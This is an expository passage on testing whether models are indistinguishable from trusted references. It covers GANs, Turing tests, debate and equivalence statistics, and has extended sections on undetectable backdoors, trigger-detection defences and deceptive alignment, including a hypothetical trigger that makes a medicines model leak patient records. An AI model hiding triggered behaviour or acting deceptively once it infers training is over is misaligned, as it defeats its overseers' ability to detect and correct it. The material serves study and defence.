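A limited tester class can also be a sensible choice. Hu and colleagues give the example of an obstruction detector for a self-driving car. If there is too little data to get its error rate below 1 percent, the remaining errors could all involve leaves, or they could all involve parked vehicles and pedestrians. Large obstructions may take less computation to recognise than plastic bags. If so, a class of small testers would catch the serious mistakes and let trivial ones through. Hu and colleagues would sometimes prefer a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest tester advantage of 0.01 to one where both are 0.1. The same approach could work for drug advice as long as the worst harms are also easy to recognise.

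More computing power can't make up for missing information. If medical files leave out whether patients smoke, a tester with unlimited computing power that has only those files may find nothing wrong with a predictor that ignores smoking. Dwork and colleagues point out that a person may easily add the missing detail, and the predictor may then fail against testers that have the fuller files. They suggest starting from the old predictor and resuming the corrections whenever the records improve.

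### Queries and code make passing harder

The correction method still works when testers can query the program, but it produces a much larger predictor. A tester that makes q queries needs a copy of the current predictor to answer each one. Every correction uses the tester twice, so it adds 2q copies of the old predictor and multiplies the size by about 2q + 1. The size bound becomes s × q^O(1/e²). With e at 10 percent and ten queries, 33 corrections could multiply the size by 21³³, or more than 10⁴³, compared with 100 when testers cannot query.

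The bound is even larger when testers can read the program's code. If the testers' size can be any fixed power of the length of the program they read, a larger program must pass tests by larger testers, which may require making the program larger again. For patient records of d bits, the bound is d raised to the power 2^O(1/e²). This number is very large, but it does not depend on the complexity of the real process.

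Access to a predictor's code helps a tester much less if the tester lacks the computing power to analyse it. If the testers' size is a fixed amount s plus only about the square root of the code's length, a predictor of size O(s/e⁴) is enough to pass. This is a concern for AI models because a laboratory may have all of a model's weights but only enough computing power for a fairly shallow analysis, and because some constructions hide behaviour from any efficient inspection.

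These sizes are only upper bounds, but Dwork and colleagues give evidence that much of the growth is unavoidable under any construction when testers can query. Their evidence uses the problem of counting cliques. In a network of people, a clique is a group who all know each other. Complexity theorists have generally believed that counting cliques of size k among n people takes time that grows like n raised to a multiple of k.

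In this construction, the correct predictions in one part of the data depend on the number of triangles in a network. In the next part they depend on the number of four-person cliques, which are groups of four people who all know each other, and later parts use larger cliques. The tester can check the triangle answers itself. To check a count of four-person cliques, it uses the program to count the triangles among each person's acquaintances, then adds these counts and divides by four, because each clique is counted once for each member. It can check five-person cliques from the four-person answers in the same way. The tester also scrambles its queries so that a few wrong answers do not make the result wrong.

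Each tester needs only about n³ steps and n queries, but a program that passes all their tests must also give mostly correct answers about the largest cliques. If the belief about clique counting is right, passing these fast tests therefore requires a hard computation, and the program's running time must grow at least as fast as n raised to a multiple of 1/e.

Nobody has proved that counting cliques is this hard. Dwork and colleagues also prove a hardness result under a milder assumption, that some problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory have no efficient randomised algorithm. That result holds only for much smaller values of e and uses a real process that may take exponential time to simulate.

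This hardness helps auditors. A program can always pass tests that don't use queries by capturing little more than its testers can compute, but when they can query it, in at least some cases it can pass only by solving problems that are too hard for them. Dwork and colleagues therefore argue that auditors of risk-prediction programs, such as those American courts use, should at least be able to query them. With the same amount of computation, an auditor who has only records of past predictions can run only weaker tests.

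The timing of the queries also matters. Suppose an auditor must finish querying the program before seeing a case, and can keep only a page of notes. Dwork and colleagues prove that if a predictor passes against circuits of a given size that see its predictions, it also passes against circuits of the same size that have such notes. The extra power of querying comes from asking questions that the case suggests. An auditor of the medicines model would similarly learn more from following up a strange reply than from asking a fixed list of questions and reading the transcripts later.

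### Fooling a neural network of limited size

Machine-learning researchers met the same limit when they began using neural networks as testers. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, produces samples such as pictures of faces, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's successes. Training ideally ends when the discriminator can do no better than chance. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked whether the generator has by then learned the real distribution.

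They showed that a generator can fool the discriminator without having learned the distribution of real faces. Such a generator could store m real faces and return one at random each time. If the discriminator has p parameters, or weights, and m is at least about p log(p/e)/e², then with high probability no discriminator of that design and size has an advantage above e. The generator can produce only m pictures, while real faces almost never repeat exactly, so the total variation distance between its output and real faces is close to 1. Giving the discriminator more real faces does not help, because the limit comes from its size.

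With a million parameters and e at 10 percent, the formula without its logarithm and constants gives a stock of 100 million faces. But a tester that compared samples with one another, instead of judging them one at a time, could detect the repetition with very little computation. It would have an even chance of seeing a duplicate after about 12,000 faces.

The argument behind this result also provides a positive guarantee. Networks with p parameters can differ in only so many significant ways, so a large enough sample gives an accurate estimate of how well each one works as a discriminator. If no discriminator of that size finds a difference in the sample, none will have much success on new faces either. But the same accuracy lets a generator pass every one of them by replaying the sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that a small measured difference may mean the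 distributions are close, or just that the discriminators are too weak to detect how they differ.

Some evidence suggests that generators exploit weak discriminators in practice. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) reports that when image generators were trained against larger discriminators, the diversity of their images grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off. The experiment left other features of the networks unchanged, and the paper calls it a crude first test. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may have a similar limitation. If the visual part of the brain is also a network of moderate size, pictures could look real to us even when the generator has not learned the true distribution.

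### People as testers

In the Turing test, which Turing proposed in 1950, the tester is a person trying to tell a human from a machine in conversation. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments first released in 2025. A judge chatted by text with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 126 students took part in one experiment and 158 online volunteers in another. Each participant played eight rounds, either as a judge or as the human in the conversation.

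The instructions given to the AI strongly affected how often judges took it for the human. When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture well, judges chose it as the human 73 percent of the time. They chose LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same persona, 56 percent of the time. When Jones and Bergen told the models little more than that this was a Turing test, the figures fell to 36 percent for GPT-4.5 and 38 percent for LLaMa. Judges chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

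Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if judges choose it as the human at least half the time. A score of 73 percent is better than 50 percent by that standard, but worse by the definition of indistinguishability. Judges who are wrong 73 percent of the time have noticed a real difference and misread it. Someone who reversed their verdicts would be right 73 percent of the time, an advantage of 0.46. LLaMa's 56 percent was the closer match, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes it as statistically indistinguishable from the people in the experiment. Dwork and colleagues similarly distinguish passing a forecasting test, which forecasters want to do as often as possible, from a distinguisher's verdict, which is neither good nor bad. A model fails if it triggers that verdict too often or too rarely.

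Longer conversations did not help the judges much. In a replication with 205 new participants and 15-minute chats, judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has also passed in Finnish, which has much less training text than English. It notes that some other versions of the test have given different results, and argues that the outcome does not depend on the model alone.

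People did better in an earlier, simpler game. *Who are you?* (2026) describes the game, in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly in 68 percent of games, and in 60 percent of those with a machine. If half the games were with people, 68 percent accuracy corresponds to an average advantage of 0.36. The two results are hard to compare because these players had less time than Jones and Bergen's judges, faced different models, and did not talk to a person alongside the machine.

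The experiments covered a small part of what human testers could do. Judges mostly made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. They tended to trust a partner who made typing errors, did not know something, or answered informally. Students did slightly better than the online volunteers, perhaps because they could ask about their own campus. The figures are averages over judges who chose their own methods, so they do not bound the best judge's advantage, let alone that of a trained judge with a week to prepare.

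Passing this test is good evidence that a model can imitate a person in a short conversation. It is little evidence about alignment, because the model was imitating strangers making small talk, and nobody had checked whether those strangers gave safe or honest advice. The model also had to hide that it was an AI. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". A company could learn more by giving pharmacists their reference books and an hour per case, and asking them to tell the model's advice from that of colleagues they trust.

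Automated judges are another class of tester. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives them 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiments, so they cannot choose the questions. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), a language model questions its partner freely and tries to tell whether the partner is another copy of the same model or an imitator. The imitator may first practise by questioning a separate copy without limit. Programs might detect statistical patterns that people miss, but they could also miss things that a person would find odd, so passing a test with automated judges does not replace passing one with human judges.

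### Making a stronger party prove its claims

A weak verifier can check claims it could never work out alone, provided a stronger party has to prove them. The clique testers used a simple form of this idea when they checked a program's harder answers against its easier ones. In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a general version, the interactive proof.

A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince an efficient verifier that a statement is true. The verifier can ask questions and toss coins that the prover cannot see. The proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement with high probability. It is sound if no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can convince the verifier of a false statement except with small probability.

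Computational indistinguishability covers only testers with limited computing power, so when a model passes a comparison, the company learns that certain testers failed to find a difference. Soundness, by contrast, covers every possible prover, so even a highly intelligent one is unlikely to get a false statement accepted. A verifier that accepts a proof in a sound system therefore has strong evidence that the particular statement is true.

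A well-known example concerns two networks, G and H, with the same number of labelled points. They are isomorphic if relabelling the points of G can turn it into H. To prove that they are isomorphic, it is enough to show a relabelling that works. Proving that none works looks much harder, since a network of 20 points has more than two billion billion relabellings. But a prover can convince a verifier as follows:

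1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen network at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says whether the shuffled network came from G or H.

If the networks are not isomorphic, the shuffled one matches only the network it came from, so a prover with unlimited time can always answer correctly by trying every relabelling. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of G has exactly the same distribution as a shuffled copy of H, so even an unlimited prover is right only half the time. A prover who falsely claims that the networks are not isomorphic therefore has about one chance in a million of answering all of 20 rounds correctly.

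The verifier gives the prover a distinguishing test that nobody can pass if the claim is false, so it doesn't have to determine on its own whether the networks match. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can verify any statement that a computer could decide with a polynomial amount of memory, even if deciding it took exponential time.

Such proofs need a precise statement to prove. A company could ask for a proof that a dose calculator never exceeds a stated limit for patients between 40 and 120 kilograms, but it could not yet ask for a proof that the model is aligned, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what the company means by "aligned". A failed proof may also be uninformative, since the prover might be unable or unwilling to prove a true statement.

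### What the debate theorems establish

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to extend this idea to questions that depend on human judgement. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which has made the better case. The method relies on a lie being easier to expose than to defend. One weakness of the original analysis was that an honest debater might need exponentially many steps of computation to win.

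In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed protocols that removed this requirement for a large class of questions. Suppose a long but explicit procedure could answer a question by consulting human judgement at many points, for example by assessing ten thousand drug trials one by one and combining the findings. One debater states the result of every step, the other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues proved that the honest debater needs little more computation than the procedure itself, while the judge needs only a small number of human judgements. The honest debater can win even if its opponent has exponentially more computing power.

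The theorem assumes that such a procedure exists, that the honest debater can carry it out, and that people judge the individual steps correctly. Human judgements may also vary. For example, two doctors may assess the same trial differently. The theorem then also requires that small changes in the probabilities of those judgements do not greatly change the final answer.

An honest debater may be sure that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting a false claim into so many parts that finding the false one is infeasible. The same three researchers addressed this problem in 2025 with a new protocol. A prover splits a claim into parts, and an estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then disputes one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

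If one part in 100 is false and neither the estimator nor the prover can tell which, the estimator does not have to find it. It can give each part a 99 percent probability of being true, and the prover has no reliable way to gain by disputing any of them. This resembles outcome indistinguishability, with the prover as the tester and the estimates as the predictions. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win with computation comparable to its opponent's if the argument is stable, which roughly means that slight changes in the probabilities of its parts do not overturn the conclusion. The proof does not cover correct arguments that depend on tiny differences in probability.

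Both debate theorems describe strategies that an honest system could use to win. Relying on debate in practice requires separately assuming that training will produce systems that use these strategies and that the human judge is reliable. The theorems also apply only to questions that are debated. A hospital could use debate to check a model's advice about a difficult combination of drugs, but the result would not cover advice that the model gives to other patients without a debate.

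## Hidden behaviour that efficient inspection can miss

Cryptographers have shown that full access to a model's weights is sometimes not enough to reveal hidden behaviour. A company that holds the weights of its medicines model can run the model on any question and study every step of the computation, but it might still miss the forty-character string that makes the model disclose patients' records.

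Their results compare a model that a supplier has trained honestly with a version altered to also respond to a secret trigger. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor. The honestly trained model replaces the pharmacists as the target. An alteration is black-box undetectable if efficient testers who can ask the model anything have only a negligible advantage in telling which version they have. It is white-box undetectable if the same is true of efficient testers who can also read all the weights.

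*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that if secure digital signatures exist, a supplier can alter any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) in a way black-box testers can't detect. For some simple training methods, the supplier can also hide the change from white-box testers if certain problems about lattices or networks are hard to solve. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for deep networks with certain restrictions on their design and inputs, the altered and honest versions can be close in total variation distance, so even a tester with all the weights and unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling them apart.

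The second result holds even for a tester with unlimited power because the honest models have the weakness too. They contain pairs of very different inputs that receive almost the same output, and on standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient search can find such a pair. The supplier of an altered model knows how to produce one for any input. The two versions therefore differ mostly in what the supplier knows, which no comparison of the models could reveal.

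Passing every efficient test still has some value. Measuring a model's accuracy on ordinary questions is an efficient test, so an undetectably altered model must be about as accurate on them as an honest one. But passing does not establish properties that must hold for every input, such as robustness. A classifier is robust if no tiny change to an input changes its answer. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if someone can undetectably alter the output of a method for training robust classifiers, no efficient check of the finished model can certify robustness. A check that accepted the robust version and rejected the altered one would detect the alteration.

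### Judging one question at a time

In these results the tester inspects a model in advance, with no particular question in mind. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the tester, called the defender, only has to decide whether a given input is a trigger for the model. For example, when a patient's question arrives, the defender checks it, and if it seems to be a trigger, the company can hold back the reply and ask a pharmacist.

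They study the problem as a game about models that answer yes or no:

1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses how often each question comes up, and picks an original model from a stated class.
2. A random draw from those questions selects the trigger.
3. The attacker picks an altered model from the same class. It must answer the trigger differently from the original, and it may differ from the original on at most a share e of questions.
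4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original model with a fresh random question, or the altered model with its trigger. The defender sees the whole model and says which case it is.

The defender never sees the two models side by side, but it can draw more random questions and see how its model answers them. A defender that guesses at random wins half the time. The defender's confidence is the probability that it wins against the best attacker. As in earlier sections, e limits the advantage any tester could get from one sample (here, a random question with the model's answer).

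### Why the trigger has to be random

An example shows how much depends on the second step. Suppose a million pairs of drugs come up equally often in questions, and every model in the class warns about exactly one pair.

If the attacker can see the trigger before choosing the original model, it can choose an original that warns about the trigger and an altered model that warns about some other random pair. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a model that warns about one random pair and a question about an unrelated pair. The two cases look the same, so even a defender with unlimited computing power can only guess. The attacker has in effect removed the original model's unusual response to the trigger instead of adding one.

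In the proper order, the original model warns about pair A, and then the draw selects pair B as the trigger. The altered model has to answer differently on B, so it must warn about B and can no longer warn about A. The defender wins by rejecting whenever the model warns about the pair in the question. This rule fails only if the random question or the trigger is A, which has a one-in-a-million chance.

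Both versions have the same class of models and the same number of changed answers. If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, they could take any two models that disagree somewhere, call either one the original, and use an input where they disagree as the trigger. Drawing the trigger at random prevents this, because the attacker has to fix the original before anyone knows the trigger. The original is therefore unlikely to be unusual at the trigger, whereas the altered model has to be.

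### How often an unlimited defender can win

The answer depends on how flexible the class of models is. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of questions for which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, models that label a dose safe up to some limit and unsafe above it have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single dose either way, but given two doses, none of them labels the smaller one unsafe and the larger one safe. Models with a lower limit as well as an upper one have a VC dimension of 2. If each model is a table with separate answers to a million questions, every pattern is possible and the dimension is a million.

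For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve a confidence of at best

1 − Θ(d × e),

or ½ if that is larger. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their detailed proof puts the smallest achievable failure rate between ½(d − 1)e and 15de. With d at 10⁶ and e at 10⁻⁹, the product is 10⁻³, and the defender fails between 0.05 and 1.5 percent of the time.

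An example with tables of answers shows why the defender cannot do better than the lower figure. Suppose one question is very common and each of the other d − 1 questions has probability e. The attacker starts from a table filled in at random and reverses the answer to the trigger. The result is also a random table, so nothing in it reveals the change. The probability that the trigger is one of the rare questions is (d − 1)e, and in those cases the defender guesses wrong half the time.

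The defender achieves the upper figure by training replacement models. It draws random questions, records the suspect model's answers, and trains a new model on them, which then answers the patient's question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh questions and takes a majority vote. It rejects if the majority answer differs from the suspect model's answer.

The method works because a set of moderate size is large enough to teach the model's general behaviour but will probably contain none of the altered answers. In the numerical example, each set has about 200 million questions. The chance that a set includes an altered answer is at most one in five, and a model learned from unaltered answers gets a random question wrong at most 0.5 percent of the time. Voting over many rounds compensates for the sets that do include altered answers. After 2,000 rounds, the chance that a quarter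 or more of the sets include one is below 0.01 percent, but that many rounds would take 400 billion answers from the suspect model.

The bound looks worse for large systems. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's companion piece to its theorem, treats a neural network's VC dimension as similar to its number of parameters. For a trillion parameters, keeping the guaranteed failure rate at 1.5 percent would require e to be 10⁻¹⁵. The piece gives two reasons for thinking this is less hopeless than it sounds. First, VC bounds are notoriously pessimistic about neural networks, and a defence based on learning would benefit wherever learning does better than the bounds. Second, if a model departed from the intended behaviour much more often than once in d questions, the departures would tend to show up in training, which would correct them.

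Besides relearning, Christiano and colleagues analyse a defence that picks a random model from the neighbourhood of the suspect one, giving less weight to models that disagree with it more often, and compares the two models' answers. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but the defender needs only one such model. They hope engineers could approximate this sampling with little computation by randomly changing the suspect model's weights.

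### Defence with limited computing power

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so the theorem does not show that a real company could run the defence. A company could run it if the class is efficiently learnable. This means that some algorithm, given random questions and their answers, will with high probability find a rule as accurate as the user asks for, in time polynomial in the size of the questions and the precision required. The defender can use that algorithm in each round of the vote, and the whole defence then runs in polynomial time as long as e is below one over a suitable polynomial.

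Defence can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, where each answer determines the next question until a leaf gives the final answer. Christiano and colleagues' defender for these trees only has to count the questions on the way to the leaf and reject the input if there are too many.

If a tree has 1,000 leaves and every feature of an input is an independent fair coin toss, a leaf 17 questions deep receives one input in 2¹⁷ (about 131,000). The leaves at that depth or deeper together receive at most 1,000 times as many, which is under 0.8 percent of all inputs. The trigger is random, so in the original tree it almost always reaches a leaf at most 16 questions deep.

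Because the altered tree's answer on the trigger differs from the original's, their answers also differ on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. If those leaves are j and k questions deep, such inputs make up at least 2^−(j+k) of all inputs. When e is 10⁻¹⁰, that share can be at most 10⁻¹⁰, so j + k is at least 34. With j at most 16, the altered tree needs at least 18 questions to reach its answer on the trigger. A defender that rejects any input requiring 17 or more questions therefore fails less than 1 percent of the time, and it has to run the tree only once.

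Patients' features are not independent coin tosses, so a hospital couldn't use this proof as it stands. The defence is still interesting because it looks at how the model reached its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and say that few examples exist. Simple versions can fail. For example, Thomas Read found a logical formula that gives a different output from a simpler one on a single input, yet even on that input each of its parts receives only common patterns of signals. A defender that checked each part for unusual activity would find none unless it first rewrote the formula.

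Researchers are trying similar ideas on neural networks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method meant to flag outputs that a model produced by an abnormal internal route, even if the outputs look ordinary. The method measures how far trusted data can account for an output, so it doesn't require interpreting the network's internal signals.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for every kind of model. They prove this for polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, and they assume that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This kind of obfuscator rewrites programs so that, if two programs behave identically and have the same size, no efficient tester can distinguish their rewritten versions. In 2021 cryptographers showed how to construct one from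 well-studied assumptions.

On these assumptions, an attacker can choose an original and an altered circuit that differ on only one input, and an efficient defender does at most negligibly better than guessing, even with the complete circuit and the trigger. A defender with unlimited computation would almost always win the same game, because e is tiny compared with one over the VC dimension. The circuit contains all the information needed to recognise the trigger, but extracting it takes more computation than an efficient defender has.

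Computing after the input arrives can still help a defender. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study a related threat, in which an attacker designs inputs to make an unaltered model fail. For a specially constructed task, and under several cryptographic assumptions, they prove that a defender who keeps computing after seeing the inputs can withstand attackers that would defeat any fixed model of limited size, even one with the same training budget. The extra computation grows only roughly as the square root of that budget.

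### Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

A company doesn't have to detect a trigger if it can stop the trigger from working. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method develops an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a dial that goes back to zero after a fixed maximum, and it gets a random 15 percent of inputs wrong. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 different values of u and takes the majority answer, the chance of error falls to about 1 percent, though the user never finds out which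 inputs the program gets wrong.

A similar method could protect a dose calculator. Suppose the correct dose is a linear function of a patient's measurements, and the supplier's calculator is accurate for most patients but gives a dangerous dose for one secret profile. When a patient arrives, the defender picks two random profiles that lie on a straight line with the patient's, asks the calculator for their doses, and uses those to work out the patient's dose without entering the patient's own profile. Each of the two profiles, taken alone, looks like a random draw from the whole population, so the calculator is probably accurate on both. The defender repeats this and takes the median to remove the effect of occasional bad answers.

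The number of questions does not depend on the number of measurements, but the errors grow with it. With ten measurements, the basic theorem turns accuracy to within 0.05 milligrams on most patients into a guarantee of accuracy to within 10 milligrams for every patient. If the only noise in the true doses is harmless random variation, a refined method reduces this growth and also stops the supplier from pushing the average answer for any patient up or down.

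The defender gets a result that is essentially the same as one from a clean model chosen without reference to the suspect one. For some yes-or-no tasks, Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this in the strict sense of total variation distance, and for an entire model at once. In one such task, the answer depends on only 10 of 1,000 random yes-or-no features. As the number of features grows, cleaning a supplied model takes polynomial time, while researchers believe that learning such a task from random examples takes longer. But the theorem requires the supplied model to be very accurate already, with at most about one error in 36 million inputs when there are 1,000 features.

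None of these methods requires access to the weights or any assumption about the supplier's honesty, and the defender can check the model's average accuracy on samples. But the inputs must follow a known distribution, and the correct answers must be close to a linear function or have some other simple structure. The 2024 paper shows that without such structure, cleaning a model takes about as many examples as learning a new one. A dose formula may well be nearly linear, but there is no obvious reason why good advice in words would have a structure the defender could use.

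The two 2024 papers also differ in what the attacker controls. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the correct answers, so their cleaning method protects even a patient whom the attacker has deliberately targeted, though only on tasks with the right structure. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the models and the mix of questions, but the trigger is chosen at random.

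Other methods rely on knowing something about the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) consider averaging a model's answers over small random changes to the input. This can disrupt a trigger that consists of a small change, if the defender knows roughly how small. But an attacker who knows what random changes the defender will make can design the trigger to survive them.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) starts from the idea that different triggers for the same misbehaviour in a language model may work through the same internal mechanism. For example, one trigger might be a particular word and another a style of writing, but both have to switch the model from refusing to complying. The defender plants their own trigger and uses it to disrupt the shared mechanism, which also disrupts the unknown trigger. This may not help against the string that makes the model disclose patients'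 records, unless the company guesses that disclosure is the behaviour to look for.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study planted triggers partly because they resemble deceptive alignment, where good behaviour in training conceals a different goal. In the analogy, the original model is really cooperative and the altered model is deceptive. The trigger is any input that suggests training is over, which may be rare in tests but common once the model is in use.

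The attacker in this analogy is the training process, and ordinary training is not designed to hide anything. The Alignment Research Center considers it rather unlikely that training would produce anything like the cryptographic construction behind the impossibility theorem. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for all circuits, but a company needs a defence only for the models that training actually produces. But most trained networks are very hard to understand, so a trigger could stay hidden in practice without any cryptography.

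*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more formal reason to doubt that training can hide things this well. It considers attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels on training examples, when everything else about the training is public. If the attack succeeds, the training procedure has learned to recognise triggers from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn to recognise them too.

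Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on one number in a sequence, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. When the rule mixed all the numbers with secret weights, accuracy for both stayed close to 50 percent, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but did not generalise to new ones.

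This is good news about attackers who can only tamper with training labels, but it does not settle deceptive alignment. The defender needs a representative collection of labelled triggers, which a company that suspects its model of deception does not have. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained labels by searching the suspect model for likely triggers and watching how it responded. This worked when a trigger consisted of a few strings that had to appear together, but most runs failed when it required ten. The theorem also requires the trigger rule to come from labelled examples. A deceptive model might instead infer when training has ended, without any example having taught it what to do then.

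The positive results are also hard to apply to deceptive models, because they need a random trigger and a deceptive model would choose its moment by reasoning about its situation. Relearning the model from samples of its own answers might not help either. The Alignment Research Center points out that the new model could become deceptive for the same reasons as the first, so every model in the majority vote might share the fault. Methods that favour simpler or more typical models could even make deception more likely if they favour general-purpose planning towards a goal.

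Unlike the defender in the game, developers can keep the training data and a record of the whole training process. The Alignment Research Center suggests new versions of the game to study how much this helps. One would require the original model to be trained on a data set. Another would let the attacker choose the trigger, provided it satisfied some condition that took a lot of computation to check. A third would give the defender a record of the attacker's computation. For the circuits in the impossibility theorem, that record would contain the attacker's secret key, and a defender with the key could easily recognise the trigger.

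## How many samples a comparison needs

Advantage and total variation distance depend on exact probabilities, such as the true rate at which a model gives dangerous advice. A company never observes these probabilities. It has to infer whether they differ between the model and the pharmacists from a finite number of replies from each. Statisticians call this two-sample testing.

### False alarms and power

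A two-sample test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that the data might refute. Here it is that the model and the pharmacists are equally likely to give any particular reply. The tester measures a difference between the two batches, such as the gap in their refusal rates, and rejects the null hypothesis if the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. To estimate what chance would produce, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two new batches, and calculate the gap again, thousands of times. If the tester rejects only when the real gap exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the test has a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent, meaning that it rejects about that often when the two systems are identical.

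A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a stated kind and size. The false-alarm rate does not measure this. Suppose the pharmacists refuse 20 percent of questions and the model refuses 25 percent. With 100 replies from each, a standard test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a power of about 13 percent, so it would miss the difference and pass the model about 87 percent of the time. The power reaches 80 percent with about 1,100 replies from each.

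A pass is therefore evidence of equality only if we know the test's power to detect a difference that would matter. An identical model would pass the 100-reply test 95 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the model that refuses too much.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what language models can report about their own computation, points out that with more than 11,000 paired trials, an ordinary significance test will reject the null hypothesis even when the effect is far too small to matter. No two separately built systems are exactly the same, so with enough data a test will almost always reject the hypothesis that they are equal.

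### Reversing the burden of proof

An equivalence test deals with both problems by changing the null hypothesis. The company chooses a margin, such as 5 percentage points, and the null hypothesis is that the two rates differ by at least that much. The company now needs enough data to reject a difference that large, so a test with too few replies produces no certificate instead of a pass.

The usual procedure is a pair of one-sided tests, which *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) attributes to a 1987 paper by Schuirmann. One is a test of the claim that the model's rate is higher by the margin or more, and the other is a test of the claim that it is lower by the margin or more. The company declares equivalence only if it rejects both claims. Running two tests does not raise the error rate, as *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response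 Data* (2026) explains. If the true difference is beyond the margin on one side, the test for that side wrongly rejects its claim at most 5 percent of the time, so both tests reject together at most 5 percent of the time.

With a 5-point margin and refusal rates near 20 percent, 100 replies from each system can't establish equivalence even if the observed rates match exactly, because the random variation is too large. With 1,100 replies from each, two systems with the same true rate would earn the certificate about 80 percent of the time.

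The result depends heavily on the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight models with similar scores, because the gap between them and another group was 30 to 48 points. *NOLLI* (2026) used a margin of 10 points to compare models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean. An ordinary test found differences of at most 4.8 points between the languages for four models, while the equivalence test certified the two languages as equivalent for all 12 models that scored above the floor. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* instead reports the smallest margin the data support. If the model's refusal rate were 1 point higher than the pharmacists' in samples of 1,100, that margin would be about 3.8 points.

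The margin has to be much smaller for severe harms. Suppose both the pharmacists and the model give dangerous advice in 0.2 percent of replies, and the company wants to establish that the rates are within 0.1 percentage points of each other. It would need to check about 34,000 replies from each to have an 80 percent chance of establishing this. It would then have the same bound on harm that indistinguishability would have given it, but only for the check it ran. When doctors discover a new dangerous drug combination, the company has to write a new check and run it on the stored replies.

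### The fewest samples that could reveal a difference

If two systems are close in total variation distance, no tester can tell them apart reliably from a few replies. The proof uses a coupling, which generates replies from both systems together while keeping each system's own distribution of replies. *A tight lower bound on non-adaptive group testing estimation* (2023) uses couplings in this way to bound total variation distance.

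In the earlier table, the target answers, declines or asks for more detail 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and the model does so 60, 25 and 15 percent of the time. The smaller percentages for each kind of reply are 60, 20 and 10, which add up to 90. So 90 percent of the time, we can give both systems the same reply, drawn in the proportions 60 to 20 to 10. The other 10 percent of the time, the target answers and the model either declines or asks for more detail, with equal probability. Each system then gives every kind of reply at the rate in the table, and their replies differ only 10 percent of the time, which is the total variation distance e.

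If we repeat this m times independently, all m pairs match with probability (1 − e)ᵐ. A tester that receives matching batches must treat them alike, so its advantage is at most

1 − (1 − e)ᵐ.

This is the limit for testers with unlimited computation, which the hybrid argument approximated as m × e. To reach an advantage of one half, a tester needs at least about 0.69/e replies, or roughly 700 if e is 0.1 percent. *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018) uses a coupling to derive a similar lower bound on the number of samples needed to distinguish two distributions.

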